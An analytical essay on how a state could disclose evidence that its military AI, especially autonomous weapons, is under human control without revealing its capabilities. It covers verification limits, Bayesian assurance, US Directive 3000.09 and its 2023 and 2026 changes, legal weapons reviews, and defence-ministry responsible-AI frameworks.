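# What a state could disclose to show that its military AI is under control without revealing its capabilities

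## What a state would be certifying, and how to judge the proof

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, sort intelligence and recommend targets. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist and peace researcher Altmann (2024) counted about 40 countries that own armed uncrewed aircraft and about 30 that develop or build their own. Human operators still choose the targets for almost all of these aircraft. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Altmann thinks early autonomous weapons may have been used in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023, and he says several important countries are working hard to develop new ones.

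Other governments, and a country's own citizens, have reason to ask whether its military AI is under control. Arms control usually relies on verification, often by foreign inspectors, but few states seem likely to open their military AI to them. Under certified national oversight, a state instead vouches for its own control of these systems and provides evidence. The evidence could be a published rule, an audit report, a summary of test results or a digital record that outsiders can check later. A disclosure is anything a state releases to outsiders as evidence of its oversight, whether to the public, to allies or to a rival in confidence. The disclosures most likely to persuade a sceptic are often the ones that reveal the most about the weapons to a rival.

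### Why inspecting the weapon itself is hard

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Any trained specialist could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers have methods for working out what the parts of a neural network do, but these do not yet produce results that the whole field would accept as conclusive.

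An observer on the ground can see a drone's bomb bays, attachment points under the wings or machine gun, and so can tell whether it is armed. The observer cannot tell whether a person or the onboard computer chooses the targets because, as Altmann points out, the same aircraft can do both and only the control software differs. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) makes a similar point about "smart" and "dumb" weapons, which may look alike because an observer can see the sensors but not the algorithm.

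*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) explains why reading the code mostly fails to prove that a military AI is under control. A machine-learning system adjusts its own inner settings during training, and even very good engineers may be unable to interpret the result. An inspector who sees only part of the code can never rule out that some hidden part takes control of the weapon, so many experts have concluded that inspection must cover everything, which no military is likely to permit. Mittelsteadt proposes opening only the subsystems that matter, such as the one that releases the weapon, and treating the rest as a closed box that is presumed to contain AI. The inspector then traces where the firing command can come from. If it can come only from a source that leads back to a human, the state has proved something useful and revealed little. However, the inspector learns nothing about how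 well the targeting software tells a truck from an ambulance, since that software sits in the closed box.

Even a perfect inspection can soon be out of date because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors leave, which takes far less time than building another missile. For this reason Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack on its own. Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that would continuously monitor the software and alert inspectors to any change, but an innocent improvement on the eve of a conflict might then look like a breach of the agreement. They also consider fixing the approved code in hardware that nobody can rewrite. A military that did this would presumably be unable to repair faults quickly, a serious drawback for people who expect to fight with the system.

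States also fear what an inspector might learn. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the transparency one side needs to be sure the other is complying may also expose weaknesses that it could exploit in a war. Software makes this problem worse because, unlike a tank, it can be copied perfectly. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto the web forum 4chan despite the company's attempts to limit access. If an inspector copied a missile's targeting model, engineers in the inspector's own country could search it for inputs that fool it.

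*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates several kinds of possible agreement by how well states could check compliance. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, the rating is "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort. For rules on computing in data centres, the projected rating goes from "no" to "yes" over the same five years. The paper uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so the weapons rating may be somewhat harsh, but the contrast between the two ratings probably holds. Verification has never required certainty. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Mittelsteadt quotes, asked only that it reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond. A state that offers disclosures in place of inspections can reasonably ask to be judged by a similar standard.

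### From certifying products to certifying the overseer

The clearest proposal for checking a country's oversight rather than each AI product comes from work on civilian technology. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies and their AI projects to national regulators. To be certified, a state would have to write the agreed international standards into its law and show that it can reliably enforce them.

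Trager and colleagues took the design from existing bodies, among them the United Nations agency that audits how states oversee aviation. The closest fit here is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Its assessors read a country's laws and judge whether the authorities carry them out, using a list of 11 outcomes that a working system should achieve. Countries with weak measures go on a "grey" or "black" list, its equivalent of refusing a certificate.

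The arrangement appeals to anyone with secrets because the national regulator sees inside the laboratory, while the international body sees only the regulator's work. Trager and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. They expected international inspectors with deep access to the most advanced firms to spread those firms' techniques, and they cite research suggesting that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, to acquire nuclear know-how.

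Their proposal leaves out the military by defining civilian AI as everything except systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. In a short companion piece, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say this is because they expect military and intelligence systems to need a distinct regulatory approach. The longer work does suggest that civilian governance could be a testing ground for processes that might one day govern militaries.

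Certified national oversight takes up that suggestion, but it lacks two features of the civilian scheme. The first is pressure from trade. States without a civilian certificate would lose access to markets and specialised chips, but a military that builds targeting software for its own use has no market to lose. The second is an outsider who signs the certificate. Hans Blix, who once led the atomic energy agency, compared its inspections to those of an elevator company, and remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had done the inspection might not be as credible. A defence ministry that certifies itself is in the owner's position, so outsiders will want to see the evidence behind the certificate and know exactly what it covers.

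### Four questions

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) reviewed certification schemes for AI and warned of two common failures. Some certificates are symbols with little practice behind them, and some programmes are put into practice but still miss their goals. With military AI, outsiders may also doubt whether there is any rule to put into practice, and whether the state applies it to all its systems or only to those it talks about. An outsider therefore has four questions to ask: whether a rule exists, whether it is applied, whether it covers every relevant system, and whether it works.

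The easiest thing for a state to show is that a rule exists. The US Defense Department has published its policy on autonomy in weapons, which Lamberth and Scharre list among a steady stream of American documents on military AI. But readers can't tell from the text alone how often officials follow the policy.

Whether a rule is applied depends on what people do under pressure. Suppose a rule requires a human to approve every target that an AI system recommends. Marijan's *Trust by Design* (2025) discusses press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each recommended target, often only to confirm that it was male. Those operators would have formally complied with such a rule while checking very little. Marijan adds that Israel has not disclosed details of its systems or procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how representative the reports are. There is also a general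 reason to expect lapses. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how fear of falling behind could lead militaries to cut testing short, especially just before and during wars.

It is harder to prove that a disclosure covers every system, since a state can report accurately on ten systems and omit an eleventh. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) warned that adding autonomy to a remote-controlled armed vehicle might only require new software, so a military could secretly prepare a fully autonomous mode for a weapon it declares to be under human control. ICRAC added that powerful autonomous weapons would probably need extensive development and testing in autonomous operation, which is difficult to hide. Swarms that attack warships would therefore be harder to hide than a modest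 change to an existing drone.

The last question is whether the rule works, meaning whether systems that go through the process behave as they should. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes a scenario in which a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Officials could have followed every step of the review for such a model, but the review would still have failed if nobody asked where the army meant to use it.

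A weak answer to any one of the questions lowers confidence in the whole claim. Suppose an outsider is 95% sure that a rule exists, 80% sure that officials apply it if it exists, 60% sure that it then covers every relevant system, and 70% sure that it works if all of that holds. Multiplying these invented figures gives about 32% confidence overall. More evidence that the rule exists could raise this to 34% at most, while strong evidence about coverage could raise it to around 53%. A state that keeps publishing rules is therefore addressing what outsiders doubt least.

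### Measuring what a disclosure is worth

Assurance is how far a disclosure should raise an outsider's confidence in the answer to one of the four questions. A standard rule of probability, Bayes' rule, turns this into arithmetic, and it is simplest in odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false: 50% is even odds, or 1, and 75% is three to one, or 3. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by the odds plus one. The rule is:

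posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the outsider believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what he should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the state's claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose an outsider gives even odds that officials apply a review rule to the weapons it names, and the state then publishes the rule. The figures here are invented. A state that applies its rule would very probably publish it, say with probability 0.95. A state that ignores its rule would probably publish it too, say with probability 0.8, because publishing is easy and looks good. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.19, so the outsider moves from 50% to about 54%.

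Now suppose that an independent audit reports that officials follow the rule. Auditors are strict and sometimes publish nothing, so even a state that follows its rule gets a clean report with a probability of only 0.6. A state that ignores its rule gets one with a probability of 0.1, when the auditors miss the problem. A clean report is therefore six times as likely if the state follows its rule, and it raises the outsider's confidence from 50% to about 86%. Even when the claim is true, a clean audit is much less likely to appear than a published rule, but it is much stronger evidence because a state with something to hide could rarely produce it.

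An outsider who had reason to expect a disclosure can also learn from its absence. With the same figures, a state that publishes no rule should lower the outsider's confidence that it is honest from 50% to 20%, since an honest state stays silent with probability 0.05 and a negligent one with probability 0.2. Publishing a rule barely raises that confidence, while refusing to publish one lowers it a good deal. This fits how such documents tend to work in diplomacy, as a condition of being taken seriously.

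The ratios for the published rule and the audit can be multiplied only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the claim. That means seeing one piece doesn't change the chance of seeing the other, both in the case where the claim is true and in the case where it is false. If this condition holds, the ratios combine to about 7.1, and the outsider's confidence in the claim reaches roughly 88%.

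Two audits may rely on the same records, supplied by the office under scrutiny. If the claim is false and the first auditors were fooled, the second will probably be fooled too. Suppose the second auditors would pass the office with probability 0.9 in that case, and 0.95 if the claim is true. The second audit then contributes a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Multiplying 6 by 6, as if the audits were independent, would give 97% confidence, when the correct figure is still about 86%. Disclosures from a single government often share a source in this way, so many of them together can be little stronger as evidence than the best one.

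Nobody has measured probabilities like these for military AI, and they will remain judgements. Small changes in them matter: if a negligent state could get a clean audit with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the ratio drops from 6 to 2 and the outsider ends at 67%. The method is most useful for ranking disclosures and for making people ask what a state in breach of its own rules would have released, a question that official reassurances tend to skip.

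### Three audiences

The public, allies and rivals all see the same disclosure, but each puts different numbers into the formula. An ally may start with high confidence because it has trained beside the forces in question and seen their procedures, while a rival starts with little. Marijan observes that states presume the worst intentions when there is little trust. The table applies the ratios from above, about 1.19 for a published rule and 6 for a clean audit, to invented starting points. In the last row, the rival suspects that the state can influence its own auditors, so it puts the chance of a clean report from a negligent state at 0.4.

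| Audience | Confidence before | After the published rule | After the clean audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 80% | 83% | 96% |
| Public | 50% | 54% | 86% |
| Rival who trusts the auditors | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| Rival who suspects the auditors | 10% | 12% | 14% |

The last two rows differ only in what the rival thinks of the auditors, and this accounts for most of the difficulty in convincing rivals. Citizens may trust a national audit office because they know its history and can see it embarrass ministers. A foreign general staff may see it as another branch of the same government. Harack and colleagues design their verification schemes around what cryptographers call a covert adversary, an actor who cheats whenever it expects to get away with it. A rival who thinks this way will discount any evidence that a cheating state could easily forge, even if the state providing it is honest.

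The audiences also care about different things. Marijan separates trust between states from trust in a system. The first is the expectation that other states will use AI predictably and keep their commitments, and the second is confidence that the tool is reliable and lawful. An ally that will fight beside the weapon needs a good deal of trust in the system, because it wants to know that the weapon works and will not fire on its own troops. A rival cares more about coverage, because an undisclosed system could surprise it. Citizens can reasonably ask all four questions, but in practice they depend on what journalists, courts and parliaments can obtain.

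### What a disclosure gives away

The assurance a disclosure provides has to be weighed against what it reveals to a rival about capabilities, weaknesses, numbers or plans. The practical way to judge how much it reveals is to ask what the rival could do with the information that it could not do before. Learning that a review board exists gives the rival almost nothing to act on. Learning that the board approved 14 systems last year gives it a number to plan against. A test summary noting that a drone's recognition software fails in fog tells it when to attack. These examples are hypothetical, but their order, from least to most useful to a rival, is probably right in most cases.

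How much a disclosure gives away depends on what the rival can already find out. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, a related set of transparency measures, states exchanged photographs of their weapon types and, for tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. Rivals could have learned much of this from spies or parades. Software has no such easily observed features. CNAS notes that the shift of military capability into software may make it harder for governments to judge each other's strength. A single true performance figure can therefore be more useful to a rival than a photograph of a tank.

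Governments manage this risk by classifying information, which affects every kind of disclosure. An authorised official who decides that releasing information could harm national security assigns it a level. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels: Confidential, where release could be expected to cause damage; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage. Readers need both a clearance for the level and a need to know the particular matter. Staff apply most markings when they write new documents, by carrying over the level of their sources or following a guide that lists what is classified about a programme. Such a guide might leave a drone's existence unclassified but make its detection range Secret. Officials can later declassify a document or release it with the classified parts removed. They can also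 share classified material with allies under agreements to protect it. Before any release, they have to consider what a rival could infer by combining it with earlier ones.

The order also forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but someone reading a redacted document cannot check whether they obeyed. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, expects these systems to remain highly classified, which will keep outside evaluation difficult. Evidence about oversight is often secret too, because test reports on a secret weapon are normally as secret as the weapon's performance. A state can usually show publicly that a rule exists, but the evidence that it works tends to be classified.

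## Published rules for approving autonomous weapons

The best-known published rule for approving autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, issued a longer version in January 2023. The longer version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is public and binds every part of the department.

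American rules require designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the right level may differ from one weapon to another. The rules therefore don't require a human to approve each target, though War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often say they do. Because the text is public, anyone can correct this mistake.

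### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers armed systems from design to use in combat. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles, and any system that is not a weapon. Software that only recommends targets to an analyst probably belongs in that last group, although it can influence who is killed. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive applies only to the Defense Department. It does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken an active part in using armed drones, or cover police or border control.

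Only some of the weapons it covers need senior review, which is approval by top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. The Wren, an invented example, is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it with an explosive charge. A soldier launches the drone from a tube and marks out a square of ground five kilometres on a side. The drone can fly for 30 minutes, and the soldier can call off an attack as long as the radio link holds. Whether the Wren needs senior review depends on small differences in how the Army intends to use it.

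| How the Wren works | Senior review? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A soldier picks one tank on a screen and the Wren homes in on it | No | Semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target |
| A soldier picks a particular formation of tanks and the Wren strikes one of them | No | The Pentagon treats a particular formation as a target the soldier has selected |
| The Wren attacks any tank of a given model that it finds in the box | Yes | A model of tank is only a class of targets, so the Wren makes the selection |
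| The soldier can switch between picking a tank and letting the Wren hunt by model | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Under supervision, the Wren rams drones that attack a staffed base in a swarm | No | Exempt as local defence against equipment |
| Under supervision, the Wren rams drones that attack an uncrewed supply truck | No | Exempt since 2023 |

A further exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

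The defensive exemptions expanded in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the trade news site Breaking Defense that he worried about the word "defending" in the new exemption for uncrewed vehicles. An armed robot that strays near enemy tanks could fight them without senior approval as long as it does not target people, even though tanks usually have people inside. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, told the site that the exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles now covers networked defence, so the supervisor and the weapon no longer have to be in the same place. If the network failed, such a weapon could still fire with nobody on site to stop it. That might save lives when an enemy jams communications before a missile attack, but Breaking Defense noted that Patriot air-defence launchers fired in error in 2003.

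### Taking the Wren through the process

If the Army wanted the version of Wren that hunts any tank of a given model, it could fly prototypes on test ranges for years before it needed senior approval. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which includes laboratory research and field experiments. Formal development starts later, at a decision point called Milestone B for the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review for others.

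Before formal development, the office in charge of the Wren has to decide whether the weapon needs the review. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which the Pentagon created in 2023. The group's members are federal employees and serving officers who represent the Joint Staff and the offices for policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal advice. The group advises on whether a weapon needs the review, helps with likely problems and supports the officials who decide, but it can't approve or veto anything. If the programme office concludes that its weapon is exempt, acquisition rules should require it to document that conclusion before development and again before fielding. The group gives this advice only when asked, and the directive doesn't require it to check exemptions that programmes claim for themselves.

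The Wren is not exempt, so the Army sends a request to the under secretary of defense for policy, who must approve it along with the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At this stage there is little to test, so they examine the design and the plans. They must be satisfied that the Wren will attack only within its box and its flight time, and that it will break off or ask the operator if it can't stay within those limits. They also check that the design accounts for the danger to, say, buses and ambulances in the box, that it guards against failure and tampering, and that there are plans for realistic tests and for following the department's AI ethics principles. Lawyers must have finished a preliminary review.

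The Department of Defense requires these tests whichever procurement route a weapon takes. Engineers verify that the hardware and software meet their specification, and validate that the system suits its intended use. Troops then use the weapon in operational testing, under realistic conditions and against an opponent who adapts. For the Wren, that would mean facing decoys, smoke, camouflage and jamming. Testers also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

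Software changes lead to further tests. The directive treats a system as moving between operating states, which for the Wren might be searching, tracking, diving and aborting. If engineers added a state in which the Wren circles back after a missed attack, the Pentagon's director of operational testing could order tests of its behaviour in that state. A change in how the drone may move between states could require testing the whole system again.

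The directive contains no pass mark for any of this. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. A Wren that mistook one lorry in a hundred for a tank and one that made the mistake once in ten thousand might both pass, depending on thresholds the directive doesn't state.

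The Wren needs approval again before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research under secretary. The officials now ask for demonstrated results. Trained soldiers must have shown that they can use the Wren with appropriate judgement, and engineers that they can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. Lawyers must have completed a full review, and someone must be watching for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

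An approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the Army substantially changed the Wren's algorithms, missions, environment or targets, or expected substantially different countermeasures, the weapon would need both approvals again. What counts as substantial is a matter of judgement, and this could be the hardest part of the rule to apply to software that engineers update every few weeks.

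### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Any of the three under secretaries involved in the approvals, or the vice chairman, can request a waiver. It removes the approvals and the checks that go with them but, on a plain reading, not the duties to test weapons and review their legality, which appear in other parts of the directive. The directive does not define urgent military need, set an end date for a waiver or require anyone to publish it, although Congress must now be notified.

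Human Rights Watch (2013) read the original directive as a ban on lethal force by fully autonomous weapons. It supported such a ban but objected that this one was temporary and could be waived. After the 2023 revision, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which works with Human Rights Watch, raised the waiver again, complained of little transparency, and thought the review process had probably never been used. The Congressional Research Service, however, states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

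The waiver is easier to defend than its critics suggest. Commanders who lose troops to a new kind of drone will want a countermeasure within weeks, and a rule that allowed no emergency exceptions would probably be ignored in a war. A formal waiver at least makes one named official responsible. Secrecy is the stronger objection, because outsiders who cannot learn how often officials waive the review cannot tell whether it still matters.

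### What publication proves

The directive is about as strong as evidence can be on the first of the four questions, whether a rule exists. It also reveals little to a rival beyond which officials sign the approvals, because it contains no performance figures and names no weapon under development.

There is little public information about whether anyone applies the rule, and it has become scarcer. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. Programmes might also have stayed in the experimental phase, or designers might have kept a human in the selection of targets partly to avoid the paperwork. That last possibility would count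 in the rule's favour, because the review would have led designers to build more cautious weapons.

The statement of zero reviews is therefore weak evidence about compliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 0.5 probability that a department faithfully applying the rule would have nothing to review in those years, and a 0.8 probability that a department evading the rule would report zero. The likelihood ratio is about 0.63, so an outsider who was 50% confident that the department was complying would drop to about 38%. An outsider who was sure that the United States had no such weapons in prospect would put both probabilities near 1 and learn almost nothing.

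After 2019 the answers became vaguer. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said that when groups in the campaign asked about past use of the process, the Pentagon told them in January 2023 that it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that officials were asked again over the following months and repeatedly declined to say whether any system had gone through the review, giving no explicit reason. In August 2023 one senior expert said that the process had started and that the rigour of the new text was "being put into practice", but that the details were classified.

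That remark is weak evidence that officials were applying the rule, since it came from an unnamed person whose job was to support the policy. The change from "none" to no comment is more informative. A government that answers while the number is zero and later stops answering invites the guess that the number is no longer zero. The government would have revealed less by refusing to answer from the start or by publishing a total every year. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

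The text is even less useful for judging coverage and effectiveness. Outsiders cannot see which weapons were claimed to be exempt or the test results that the approving officials relied on.

### Noticing when the rule changes

The best reply to these doubts is that publication lets outsiders see when a government loosens its own rule, as they did in 2023. The Department of Defense presented the new version as a sign of its commitment to being a "transparent global leader", and Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, reviewed the new text for the Center for a New American Security. Because both versions were public, he and Kallenborn could tell reporters which exemptions had widened, and readers could check the official description.

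Comparing versions also guards against false alarms. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a journal article, points out that the definitions now refer to an "operator" where the 2012 text had "human operator". The change probably does not mean that software could now supervise a weapon, because the 2023 directive's glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system.

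A government could change a secret rule overnight without anyone outside knowing. If the rule is published, weakening it causes the government some embarrassment, and allies and legislators have specific text to ask about. This benefit depends on the government publishing later versions too.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. He signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), so the update was due by 3 September. The firm thought the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

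The memorandum describes the new text only in general terms: it must keep up with advances in AI, support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and follow the memorandum's wider policy. That policy requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to test rigorously and make sure that their AI is controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A directive that met these requirements could be either looser or stricter than the 2023 version.

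No replacement for the 2023 directive had come to light by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still described the update as pending on 24 July and argued for tighter definitions. The Pentagon may be late, may have posted a new text on its directives website without announcing it, or may have issued one that only officials can read. Outsiders therefore can't be sure what, if anything, has changed, and the 2023 version remains the latest known to be public. By law the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, so some legislators should find out even if the public does not.

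The memorandum also orders a classified annex on sensitive national security issues. The specific issues are not public and may have nothing to do with approving weapons. But if part of the approval procedure moved into a secret document, outsiders comparing public texts would miss the change.

Yearly reviews could help outsiders by giving them a new text to compare each time officials revised the rule. They would also make the rule less useful as a commitment, because a rival has little reason to rely on a procedure that may change within a year. Legislation would be more stable. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported this in June.

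### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

A government can also change how it approves weapons without amending its best-known rule. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, which detect, jam or shoot down drones. The memorandum responded to unauthorised drones appearing over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported its public release on 2 October.

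ExecutiveGov, a site for government contractors, summarised the changes. Lawyers should complete their review of a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone unit. If an official does not answer a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office.

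Reusing another service's test data is sensible when the weapon and the use are the same. The 10 days are also less drastic than they sound, since the clock starts only when the lawyers have what they need. In a reprint of the department's press release, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the deadline applies "generally". The release also states that the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use or authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War alongside its legal name since September 2025.)

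An official who refuses a request must now justify the refusal in writing to a unit whose task is to field these weapons quickly. The published summaries list no similar duty for an official who approves one, so approving is easier.

The ordinary testing, safety and legal checks matter more for counter-drone weapons than for most others. A supervised weapon that shoots down drones attacking a base will usually be exempt from senior review under the directive's exemption for local defence, so these are the only checks it goes through before troops receive it.

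The memorandum changed again within weeks. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a version dated 5 November, which Vincent obtained. This version routes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. It also drops a line about coordinating a fielding review with that deputy's help. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes, which may only reflect office structure. Vincent could identify them because the September version was public.

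### Legal weapons reviews

A legal weapons review is a state's own check on whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires every party to conduct one when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The United States never joined the protocol, but its own directives require such reviews, including for modified weapons.

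For the Wren, lawyers would first ask whether any treaty bans that type of weapon, and whether it causes needless suffering. A small explosive charge aimed at a tank should pass both tests. Whether soldiers can direct it at military targets is harder to judge, because that depends on where they use it. The lawyers therefore need the test data, and they may approve the Wren only for certain terrain. They also have to decide when a software update has changed the weapon enough to need a new review.

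Several states have published their procedures for reviewing weapons. The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence described its reviews in a 2016 publication, and Australia set out its process in a paper for United Nations talks in 2018. Sweden established its reviewing body by a published ordinance, and the United States publishes its military regulations on the subject. Most of the more than 170 parties to the protocol have not published their procedures. Many have never shown that they have a standing procedure, so outsiders cannot tell whether they carry out reviews in secret or not at all.

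Published results are much rarer. The protocol does not require states to release them, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which issued a guide to these reviews in 2006, accepts that states need not disclose their findings. A useful opinion on the Wren would record how often it misidentifies vehicles and where soldiers may not use it, and an enemy who read it could move its tanks to those places. Officials may also want to keep legal advice confidential so that lawyers write frankly and opponents cannot quote their doubts in court.

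There are exceptions for weapons that involve few secrets. In 1997 a US Army legal journal published the review that found the military's combat shotgun lawful. A review of an autonomous weapon is harder to publish, because its reasoning depends on how well the weapon's software performs.

A state could publish a list of the reviews it has completed, or the number that ended in restrictions or rejection. An announcement that a weapon passed is weak evidence, since governments rarely announce the ones that failed. A count that included rejections would be more persuasive, because if no weapon is ever rejected, the review is hard to tell from a formality. But a rival could use the count to estimate how many new weapons were on the way.

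## Responsible-AI principles, toolkits and ethics boards in defence ministries

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, but armed forces also use AI to sort surveillance footage, schedule repairs and screen recruits. Several defence ministries have written general rules for all these uses, often called "responsible AI" rules. They usually begin with a short list of principles. Some ministries add toolkits that turn the principles into questions for project teams, or set up ethics boards with members from outside government.

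### Six frameworks compared

The Pentagon adopted five principles for military AI in February 2020, after the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had worked on them for 15 months. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), these systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

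In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, issued six tenets for carrying out the principles, on subjects such as governance, training and troops' trust in the systems. In June 2022 she signed an implementation pathway, which has 64 work items according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls the toolkit the cornerstone of that plan. The office announced the toolkit in *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023) and a version for generative AI, which produces text and images, in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

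Britain's Ministry of Defence published five similar principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It turned them into instructions for its staff in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. Teams must assess the ethical risks at the start of an AI project and again whenever the project changes enough to alter them. Who approves a project depends on its risk rating. The organisation running it can approve minor risks, while critical ones go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Each organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its executive board must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

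These instructions are looser than the word "must" suggests. The rating depends on the risk that would remain if the planned safeguards worked as intended, so a team that is too confident in its safeguards can rate its project too low for it to reach senior officials. The cover note also describes the publication as in many ways an "aiming point" and says organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

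In 2021 NATO's members committed themselves to six principles, which resemble the American ones but add lawfulness and explainability. In October 2022 the alliance's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*, a summary on a digital-policy website, reports that each member state appoints one nominee and that the nominees come from various sectors. The board began writing a certification standard in February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. The announcement shows only that work began. A finished standard would let allies check each other's claims against the same text.

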